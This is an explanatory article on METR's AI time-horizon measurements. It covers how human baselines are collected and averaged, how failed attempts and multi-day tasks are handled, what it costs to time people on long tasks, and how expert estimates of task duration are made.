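# Human baselines for long tasks in AI time-horizon measurements: cost, estimated durations and uncertainty

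## What a time horizon is and where human time enters it

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do, stated as a length of human working time. An agent here is an AI model plus the software that gives it tools and keeps it going from one step to the next. An agent with a time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

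METR wanted to compare AI systems of very different ability. The usual tool is a benchmark, a set of test problems scored by the percentage a system gets right. Kwa and colleagues objected that benchmark problems are often artificial and often chosen because current models fail them, and that within a year or two models solve nearly all of them, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between models. No single benchmark of this kind is much use for comparing GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent paragraph, with a coding agent from 2025. The time a task takes a human is a scale that can cover both, and it is familiar to anyone who has had a job.

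This choice requires measuring how long each task takes a person who is good at that kind of work. That is fairly easy for a ten-minute task but slow and expensive for a three-day one, and METR has mostly relied on estimates for the longest tasks it uses. This matters much more now that the leading agents have horizons of many hours than it did when the best had horizons of a few minutes.

### What the number means

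METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. That probability is 50% unless stated otherwise, and METR also reports horizons at 80%.

In a January note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run unattended, but the agent's running time is not used in the calculation. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write a program in one go and need to look up less.

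The 50% success rate at an agent's time horizon mostly reflects which tasks of that length the agent can do, and only partly chance variation between runs. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

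Two further conventions matter for long tasks. First, a task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Second, the person being timed is skilled but new to the project, like a contractor or a recent hire. METR thinks its durations probably overstate how long an expert would need in their ordinary job, where they already know the code.

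A horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the same method to visual computer use (clicking through programs on a screen).

### The tasks

The original task suite, the fixed set on which every agent gets its score, had 170 tasks from three sources. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that range from one minute to thirty hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult machine-learning research-engineering problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

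Each task needs a human duration. Where possible, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and times them. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the geometric mean of the successful times is the task's measured duration. If no one has tried the task, or no one has succeeded, an expert or a METR researcher judges how long it would take, which gives an estimated duration.

Human performance also determines what counts as success. Many tasks have a clear right answer, but others produce a score, such as how much faster a program runs. Kwa and colleagues marked each score as a pass or a failure using a threshold for each task. In HCAST the threshold was the target that human participants had to reach, and in RE-Bench it was the average score from human attempts of seven to nine hours.

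### The success curve

An agent then attempts every task several times (eight in the original study), and each attempt goes down as a success or a failure. Agents fail more often as the human duration rises. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as follows:

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(human duration)

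The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The number α reflects how strong the agent is overall, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the human duration doubles. The formula uses the logarithm of human duration because the tasks range from one second to thirty hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and on a linear scale the short tasks would be bunched together near zero.

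The 50% horizon follows in two lines. Set the log-odds to zero, so that α = β · log₂(human duration). Then log₂(human duration) = α/β, and

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Kwa and colleagues write this curve in an equivalent form, with the horizon as one of the two unknowns. They fit it by logistic regression, which picks the α and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

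Take an invented agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and durations in minutes.

| Human duration | log₂(minutes) | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 h 8 min | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 h 32 min | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 34 h 8 min | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be four to one, a log-odds of about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 26 minutes. The gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

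Now suppose the human durations were all twice as long as people really needed. The agent's passes and failures stay the same, but correcting the durations lowers each log₂ value by one, so α becomes 3.6 and the horizon becomes 2⁶ = 64 minutes.

A single α and β have to fit the whole range of tasks, so an agent's results on very short tasks affect even a horizon of many hours. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved, because without those occasional failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

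### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend comes from one more regression, which fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. If the line rises by b units a day, the horizon doubles every 1/b days. For example, if one model has a 30-minute horizon and another released fourteen months later has a two-hour horizon, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every seven months. The success curves are fitted without release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

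Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to twelve leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. They found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For horizons measured at 80% success, the doubling time was 204 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, the earliest model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, one of the latest. This increase of about 3,300 times amounts to between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years, which alone would suggest a doubling time closer to six months. The fitted estimate is longer because o3 lies well above the line, which Kwa and colleagues thought might mean that progress had sped up in 2024.

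The interval on the slope is much narrower than the interval on any one model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's horizon, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope much. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any single horizon.

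The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, it found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The original study set the pattern for how people would use the trend line, by extrapolating it. Although the longest task in its suite took 30 hours, it extended the trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and arrived at a central date of mid-2029.

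### Why the human durations carry so much weight

If METR had no human durations, only a record of which agent passed which task, it could still place agents and tasks on one scale. It could use item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which treats a task as harder if only strong agents pass it, and an agent as stronger if it passes hard tasks. The scale would have no unit, however, because stretching or shifting it would not change how well it fits the data. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, works this way. Nguyen and Fithian observe that this lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

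In their own analysis of METR's data, they fitted an item-response model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, which gave each system a unitless ability score. Once stretched and shifted, the leading systems' scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The test is imperfect because their model uses human durations to help predict how hard a task is. Still, to convert ability scores to minutes, they had to use the scale of METR's horizons, and the only source of hours and minutes in that scale is the people who did the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

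This connection is weakest for long tasks, those that take a skilled person eight hours or more, mainly because hardly anyone has timed them. The January 2026 suite contained 31 long tasks. METR had measured durations for 5 of them, and the other 26 (84%) had estimates. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share without a usable measurement at 29%. Measurements are missing largely because of cost. In its January note, METR says that building tasks and timing people on them are both very expensive, and that it did the minimum work needed to establish a sufficiently robust result.

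The regression does not account for any of this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR treats each human duration as precisely known. A task that four people finished in about nine hours and a task that one researcher estimated would take about nine hours enter the regression as the same number.

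Estimated durations did little harm when measuring older models, whose success curves crossed 50% among tasks of a few minutes, but the strongest models of 2026 cross 50% among tasks whose durations are mostly estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the specific number literally, partly because so many of the long tasks have guessed durations. The interval reflects only chance variation in which tasks were in the suite and how the runs went, so errors in the human durations would add to the uncertainty. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting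 harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human duration makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount, which may not hold for longer tasks even if human times are measured better. Nguyen and Fithian found it roughly true over most of the range up to 30 hours, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason in advance to expect new, longer tasks to follow the same pattern. If difficulty levels off again past 30 hours, an agent could go from a two-day horizon to a week-long one with very little change in what it can do.

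## Timing people on a task

METR first looks for people who might do the task as part of their job. Hardly any people picked at random do this sort of work, so timing them would be of little use for judging what an AI agent could take over. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the 2025 study, gave this reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.

### The procedure

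METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks and gives them the same instructions as the AI agent. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and come with any code, data or documentation the task needs. On the HCAST tasks, baseliners also work in the same computing environment as the agent. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can, and offers bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. It stops paying them after eight hours on a task. METR records baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers can look for cheating, and it discards attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

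When the baseliner submits, a program scores the work. If the score reaches the task's target, the time on the clock counts towards the task's duration.

For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time in advance and told people to get the best score they could. The human attempts therefore only determine the score an agent needs to pass.

METR timed the very short SWAA tasks differently because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is far too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR staff did each one three or four times in a purpose-built web app. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered.

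For the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. The SWAA tasks account for 249 baselines (236 of them successful) and almost none of the hours. The other 558, from HCAST and RE-Bench, averaged about four and a half hours each, and 286 of them (51%) succeeded. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues report the same 286 successes out of roughly 460 attempts, all on HCAST, which would make the success rate 62%. The 558 may include RE-Bench attempts, which had no target to reach.

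Many long and expensive attempts produced no completion time. Kwa and colleagues had to rely on estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. They knew every task was possible because someone had completed each one at least once, but many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so their times did not count as baselines.

### Skill and context

Most of the baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured durations shorter than an average engineer's. METR points out in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

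Baseliners are also new to the project, which instead makes the measured durations longer. A programmer who maintains a piece of software remembers its past bugs and can tell whether a quick patch will do, but baseliners lack this context.

To measure how much longer contract baseliners take than maintainers, Kwa and colleagues recorded how long maintainers took to fix a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They then gave some of those issues to baseliners. Four issues have times for both groups.

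| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The contractor's fix for issue 8 was also poor, scoring 0.25 out of 1 where the maintainer's scored full marks.

Kwa and colleagues describe the result as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times. But the last column shows that the contractors needed roughly 60 to 90 extra minutes on every issue, whether the maintainer took five minutes or twenty, which suggests a more or less fixed delay while newcomers find their way around. If so, lack of context adds little to a ten-hour task, but it adds a great deal if newcomers are many times slower throughout. Four short issues are too few to show which is true, and a large codebase might take weeks to learn.

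Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models from 2024 on the issues, and their success rates were roughly what one would expect from the contractors' times. The maintainers' times predicted the models' success poorly. Issue 11, for example, involved writing simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed in about 30 attempts. These results are the best evidence for timing people who are new to the project, although they come from few issues and old models. Contractors often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

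METR designs most of its tasks to need little context, but some of the effect remains. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead matters much less in an eight-hour task.

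### Averaging the successes

Times vary a great deal even among people who finish the same task. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR found that 80% of single successful attempts fell within about a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which it estimated from the average of the attempts. The times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, so a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it.

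For data like these, METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the times together and takes the root. If three people finish a task in 4, 6 and 15 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 360, or 7.1 hours. The arithmetic mean is 8.3 hours, because the slowest person has more influence on it. The geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the times, which suits a success curve that also uses the logarithm of human duration. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' results better than the arithmetic mean does.

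An employer budgeting for many such tasks would have reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, because it has to pay slow workers for all their hours. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean would make the averages about 25% longer. That would also lengthen horizons, but would have little effect on the doubling time if the increase were similar for short and long tasks.

Averaging also reduces the noise. METR typically gets about four attempts at a task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If all four succeed, the factor of three shrinks to about 1.6. If only one succeeds, the estimate of the task's duration is as uncertain as one from any single attempt.

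### What to do with failed attempts

Suppose five people tried the task. Three finished, in 4, 6 and 15 hours, and the other two gave up after 20 hours. METR's method drops the two failures and records 7.1 hours. That looks too short, because two of the five worked for nearly three times as long without finishing.

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live, can include them. A medical trial usually ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients survived longer than the trial lasted. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. When people are timed on a task, finishing takes the place of dying, and each abandoned attempt is recorded as "longer than 20 hours".

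The most common technique is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It starts with everyone unfinished and goes through the completion times in order. At each one, it multiplies the share still unfinished by the fraction of people then working who did not finish at that moment.

| Time | People still working | Finish | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 6 hours | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
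| 15 hours | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 20 hours | 2 | 0 (both give up) | 40% |

The median is the first time at which no more than half of the attempts remain unfinished, which is 15 hours. The same five attempts therefore give a duration of 7.1 hours if the failures are left out and 15 hours if they are counted. The increase comes entirely from counting the failures and not from switching from a geometric mean to a median, because the median of the three successes alone is only 6 hours.

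The estimate also depends on when people give up. If the two who gave up had quit after five hours, only two people would have been working at the six-hour mark. The estimated share unfinished would have fallen from 80% to 40% at that point, giving a median of 6 hours. People who leave early reveal little about how long the task takes, so they have little influence on the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

Kwa and colleagues dropped failures because they could not easily collect enough attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time. Rein agreed on AXRP that a competent person's failure is evidence of difficulty, but said that METR would need more people per task to use it well. The example shows why. If four people instead of two had given up at 20 hours, 57% would still not have finished by the end, and the median would be known only to exceed 20 hours. A statistician could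 estimate the median by assuming that the times follow a lognormal curve, but the estimate would then depend on the part of the curve that nobody observed.

Their other reason was that people often fail for reasons that are unrelated to the task's length and do not apply to AI models. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

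Dropping a failure is reasonable if the person would otherwise have taken about as long as those who succeeded. That is probably true of a baseliner who leaves after 40 minutes for a better-paid task. It might also be true of the two people who gave up after 20 hours, if they were web developers and METR had given them a cryptography problem. In that case 7.1 hours would be closer to what a qualified person needs, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be too long. But if the two were well qualified and could not get the program to work, they failed because the task was hard, and dropping them makes it look easier than it is. Even the Kaplan-Meier estimate may then be too short, because it assumes that people who stop would have finished at the same rate as those who kept working, and people who are stuck probably would not.

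Kwa and colleagues write that "a substantial fraction" of the baseliners' failures seemed irrelevant to models, but give no number. They also fitted a success curve to the baseliners, as if the group were a single AI agent. Since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, they expected a human time horizon of about eight hours but got about 1.5 hours. They think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low, which is plausible, but some of the shortfall could also come from tasks that were harder than their recorded durations suggest.

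The argument for dropping failures is weakest for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes biases durations downwards, especially on longer tasks, where baseliners often succeed less than half the time. They are less confident in those durations. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

The eight-hour limit on pay makes this bias worse. If everyone stopped working when the pay did, about 30% of people would finish a task that typically takes 12 hours, given the spread METR found between baseliners. The geometric mean of their times would be just under five hours. Adding more baseliners would not help, because the slower ones would still not finish. To measure such a task properly, METR would have to pay people to work for much longer or treat the unfinished attempts as censored.

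Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a more philosophical objection to counting only successes in a conversation with Rein. Most people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes. Those who know how to solve a certain simple kind of differential equation may need about as long, but far fewer people know how. If only successes count, the two problems have about the same duration, although the second is harder in an obvious sense. Rein replied that METR wants to leave out this kind of difficulty. Other benchmarks already test whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and models do very well on them while still failing at mundane jobs with many steps. Rein hoped that the time an expert needs would come closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative. His argument justifies ignoring the failures of people who lack the background,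 but not those of experts who run out of time.

### When a task lasts several days

Choosing between working time and elapsed time hardly matters for a task that takes an afternoon, but it makes a large difference for one that takes a week. METR counts working hours, which is why Kwa and colleagues treat a month as 167 hours. But a baseliner may work out the solution after stopping the clock, which makes the recorded time too short, or may spend an hour every morning recalling where they left off, which adds time that an uninterrupted worker would not need. Machine learning tasks add a complication, because a person can start a training run in the evening and collect the results the next day. Counting the night would add many hours in which nobody worked, but excluding it ignores a delay that was part of the work.

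People also learn about the project during a long attempt. METR's durations are for someone new to the project, but a baseliner on a four-day task is no longer new by the third day. If METR hired the same person for a second, equally hard task on the same codebase, they would probably finish it faster. Kwa and colleagues note that new hires often need weeks before they contribute much. A duration of several weeks may therefore include a lot of learning, and two baseliners with different backgrounds could take different amounts of time mostly because one had more to learn.

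The use of AI tools may be the hardest problem in timing people on a task. METR restricted these tools in the HCAST baselines but allowed them in RE-Bench. Because RE-Bench fixes the time, any help from AI raised people's scores, and Kwa and colleagues warn that these scores may overstate human performance. If so, an agent needs a higher score to pass than it would if people had worked without AI.

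If METR let baseliners use AI on an ordinary timed task, the duration would depend on which model they had. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If baseliners always worked with the latest AI, human durations would shrink with each new release, and a better agent could get a shorter time horizon than an older one simply because the baseliners had better help.

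Banning AI keeps the unit of measurement stable, but it is becoming harder to find people who will accept the ban. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to join a separate METR productivity experiment, begun in August 2025, because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still agree may not be typical, and a ban that lasts several days is harder to accept than one that lasts an hour. Allowing AI also makes time harder to measure. Becker and colleagues judged their time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, because there is no obvious way to divide an hour between three jobs that a person supervises simultaneously.

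## What it costs to time people on long tasks

Anyone who times people on long tasks has to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. A simple formula gives the total:

cost = (tasks × successes wanted per task ÷ success rate) × hours per attempt × hourly pay + recruitment + quality checks + task construction

The part in brackets is the number of attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, three successes take six attempts on average.

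### What METR pays

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for baseliners, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, with more for very skilled people. METR did not require formal credentials because it judged applicants on a sample task. At those rates, the 2,529 hours of baselines in the study by Kwa and colleagues would have cost between $253,000 and $632,000, depending on the bonuses. A single eight-hour attempt at a RE-Bench problem would have cost $800 to $2,000.

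METR's rates were higher in 2026, when it needed people for much longer tasks. Matt Putz, who recruited baseliners for METR, reports that it ran formal baselines for only three tasks. It looked for the best-qualified people for each one, at $200 to $350 an hour.

The higher rate may be good value. Someone who charges $200 an hour and succeeds 51% of the time, the average success rate in the 2025 study, costs about $390 per hour of successful work, including pay for failed attempts. A specialist who charges $350 an hour and succeeds 90% of the time costs about the same, would probably finish sooner, and would leave METR with fewer failed attempts to interpret.

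If METR times long tasks on unusually strong people, those tasks will look shorter than they would if timed on the general pool of contractors it used for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler warns that using stronger baseliners on harder tasks could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

### Two worked budgets

Suppose METR wants three successes on each of ten 40-hour tasks. At the 2025 success rate of 51%, 30 successes would take between 58 and 59 attempts, or about 2,340 hours at 40 hours each. That is nearly as many hours as the whole 2025 study took. At $200 to $350 an hour, wages would total $470,000 to $820,000.

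For ten 200-hour tasks, each five weeks of full-time work, the same calculation gives about 11,700 hours and $2.3 million to $4.1 million in wages. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. The wages would take roughly half to four-fifths of that.

Both budgets assume that failed attempts last as long as successful ones, that the average attempt takes exactly 40 or 200 hours, and that people succeed as often on long tasks as they did in 2025. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

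| Assumption | Hours for ten 40-hour tasks | Wages, ten 40-hour tasks | Wages, ten 200-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,340 | $470,000–820,000 | $2.3–4.1 million |
| One success per task instead of three | 780 | $160,000–270,000 | $0.8–1.4 million |
| Failed attempts stop halfway | 1,770 | $350,000–620,000 | $1.8–3.1 million |
| Failed attempts last twice as long | 3,480 | $700,000–1.2 million | $3.5–6.1 million |
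| Average paid time is 25% longer | 2,930 | $590,000–1.0 million | $2.9–5.1 million |
| 25% of attempts succeed | 4,800 | $960,000–1.7 million | $4.8–8.4 million |

Paying for one success per task cuts the bill by two-thirds, but each duration then rests on one person's time, and times vary widely between people. Extra successes reduce the error from this variation, but not errors that shift every task's duration in the same direction, as when a recruiter consistently finds fast workers. ErnestScribbler calculates that a shared error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

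The third and fourth rows depend on when people give up. When people quit early, METR spends less but learns little about how long the task takes. METR pays $16,000 to $28,000 for each person who is still stuck after 80 hours.

The 25% in the fifth row is how much the arithmetic mean, which determines the wages, exceeds the geometric mean, which goes into the data. A task recorded as 40 hours would therefore cost about 50 hours of pay per attempt.

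The success rate is the hardest of these numbers to guess, because the 51% comes from much shorter attempts. The total also depends on how much the rate varies between tasks. If people succeed 80% of the time on five of the ten tasks and 20% of the time on the other five, the average is still 50%, but the 30 successes take 3,750 hours instead of the 2,400 they would take if every task had a 50% success rate. METR could save money by abandoning the five hard tasks, but the remaining tasks would be unusually easy for people, given their length.

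METR could also fix the number of attempts and accept the successes it gets. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours and cost $640,000 to $1.1 million. With a 51% success rate, about 12 of the 50 tasks would have no successful attempt, and METR would still have to estimate their durations.

### Recruitment, checks and building the tasks

A person can attempt a task as a newcomer only once, so getting three successes takes about six people per task. If each of the ten tasks needs a different kind of specialist, METR has to find nearly 60 people. Its advertisement asked baseliners for at least 16 hours of work, which is enough for several short tasks but less than half of one 40-hour attempt.

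Keeping tasks secret probably makes it harder to find suitable experts. *Bounty*, an earlier call for new tasks, told contributors to keep instructions and solutions off the public web so that they would not end up in AI training data. A recruiter under the same rule cannot post a task's instructions online to attract people with the right expertise.

Mistakes also become more expensive as tasks get longer. If METR discovers a fault in a 40-hour task only after six people have tried it, it has wasted roughly $50,000 to $80,000. If a reviewer finds that a baseliner used a forbidden AI tool 150 hours into a 200-hour task, throwing out the attempt costs $30,000 to $52,500. Watching even a tenth of the footage from the 40-hour budget would take 234 hours, or about six working weeks.

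Ideas for tasks are cheap by comparison. *Bounty* offered $20 for an idea that METR turned into a full specification, paid as a 10% chance of $200. The expensive part is building the working environment, writing the scoring program and making sure the task is possible. The surest way to check that a task is possible is to have a person do all of it, which for a 200-hour task adds five weeks of skilled work before the first baseline starts.

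### Problems that higher pay does not solve

The people best qualified for a difficult task usually have jobs. Someone who can spare ten hours a week would need 20 weeks, or 140 days, to finish a 200-hour task. In January METR estimated that the leading models' time horizon doubles every 131 days, so it could double before the baseliner finished. METR can have many people working at once, but it cannot shorten any one attempt by dividing it among several people.

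Long attempts also give people more time to drop out. Suppose one in ten of the remaining baseliners leaves each week because of illness, a new job or boredom. After five weeks of full-time work, 59% would remain, compared with only 12% after 20 weeks of part-time work, and some of those would still fail the task. Better pay or a bonus for finishing might lower the weekly rate, but even a low rate adds up over several months.

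People may also strongly resist the ban on AI tools, as METR found in the developer experiment that Becker and colleagues describe. The 57 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When METR (2026) surveyed them, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

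A baseliner on a long task would face much the same choice, for a week or more at a time. But METR can offer baseliners more money. It paid the developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in its first study. METR thinks the cut contributed to their reluctance, but attributes most of that reluctance to rising expectations of what AI can do. Rates of $200 to $350 an hour would probably persuade some people who refused at $50. METR also suggests running shorter, more intense experiments, but an experiment that times people on a 200-hour task can't be short.

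Even programmers who accept the ban on AI may take longer than equally able programmers did in 2024, because after a year of working with AI agents every day they may be out of practice at doing everything by hand. Longer recorded durations would raise the horizons of the models that METR tests on those tasks, with no change in what the models can do. No experiment has measured the size of this effect.

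Everyone in METR's November pilot worked with AI, so the pilot avoided the ban on AI use but cannot show how long the task takes a person without AI.

### Why the bill grows as models improve

The tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and by early 2026 the leading models had nearly exhausted even the expanded suite. To keep measuring them, METR needs tasks near the length at which they fail half the time. Each time the horizon doubles, those tasks become twice as long and each success costs twice as much:

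successes = budget × success rate ÷ (hours per attempt × hourly pay)

At $250 an hour, $1 million pays for 4,000 hours. The table uses the 2025 success rate throughout.

| Task length | Successes from $1 million | Tasks with three successes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 256 | 85 |
| 16 hours | 128 | 42 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 21 |
| 64 hours | 32 | 10 |
| 128 hours | 16 | 5 |
| 256 hours | 8 | 2 |

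If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would go from the table's top row to its bottom row in less than two years. To time the same number of tasks at each new length, METR would have to increase its spending nearly sevenfold every year. All of this money would go on new tasks, because METR can keep the durations it has already paid for. The table probably understates the cost of the new tasks, because it assumes that people succeed as often at 256 hours as at eight and that specialists charge no more than generalists.

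### The cost of running the agents

Agents are much quicker to test than people. For a full evaluation, METR runs an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory take about a day, but they take at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs for cheating. On the RE-Bench problems, METR found that agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts, and at much lower cost.

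Ten 40-hour tasks would need 60 agent runs. Each run would have to cost between $7,800 and $13,700 for the total to match the cost of the human baselines in the first budget.

METR has to pay for agent runs with every new model, but it can reuse a human duration for as long as the task remains useful. If the 40-hour tasks stayed useful for 50 models, the wages would come to less than $17,000 per model. METR introduced its expanded suite in late January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added only eight models to its results page between those dates. If the 40-hour tasks also stayed useful for only eight models, the wages would come to between $59,000 and $102,000 per model.

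## Estimating durations when nobody has been timed

According to METR's January 2026 announcement of its TH1.1 suite, the original suite, TH1, had measured durations for six of its 14 tasks of eight hours or more (43%). In TH1.1 the share fell to five of 31 (16%), just as the leading models were approaching tasks of that length. Estimates are less common among shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the durations in the whole suite are estimates, which amounts to about 66 tasks. Since 26 of those are long tasks, about 40 of the 197 tasks under eight hours have estimated durations.

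Even the five measured durations may be less reliable than they sound. METR does not say in the announcement which five long tasks it counts as measured, but TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench problems, whose length METR fixed at eight hours in advance. If these are the five tasks, no duration of eight hours or more in the suite comes from timing people until they succeeded.

### An expert's judgement

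In the simplest method, a METR researcher reads the task and judges how long a skilled newcomer would need, sometimes after consulting an expert. This assumes that the judge can foresee most of the work. Someone who knows the solution may think only of the direct route and leave out the time a newcomer would spend on approaches that fail. Experts may also estimate their own time instead of a newcomer's. On METR's own repository issues, a maintainer's time would have underestimated a contractor's by a factor of 5 to 18.

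The best available test of such estimates is in METR's March note on modelling assumptions. METR took tasks that had at least one successful baseline and an estimate written beforehand, and treated the baselines as the true length. 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of that length, compared with a factor of about three for a single successful baseline. An expert's estimate is therefore only somewhat less accurate than timing one person.

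METR does not report how many tasks it compared, or whether the estimates were usually too long or too short. In its later calculations, it assumes the estimates are right on average. Some of the apparent error comes from the baselines, because the average of a few people's times is itself uncertain. But the comparison could only include tasks that someone had finished under baseline conditions. METR relies on estimates for tasks that nobody finished or nobody attempted, and experts may be worse at judging those.

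When METR gets a successful baseline, it stops using the estimate, which wastes some information. If an expert estimated 40 hours and one baseliner then finished in 20, METR would record 20 hours. Weighting the two numbers by their reliability gives about 26 hours, with an 80% range of a factor of 2.2 either way, which is narrower than the range from either number alone. This works only if experts are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the baseliner's.

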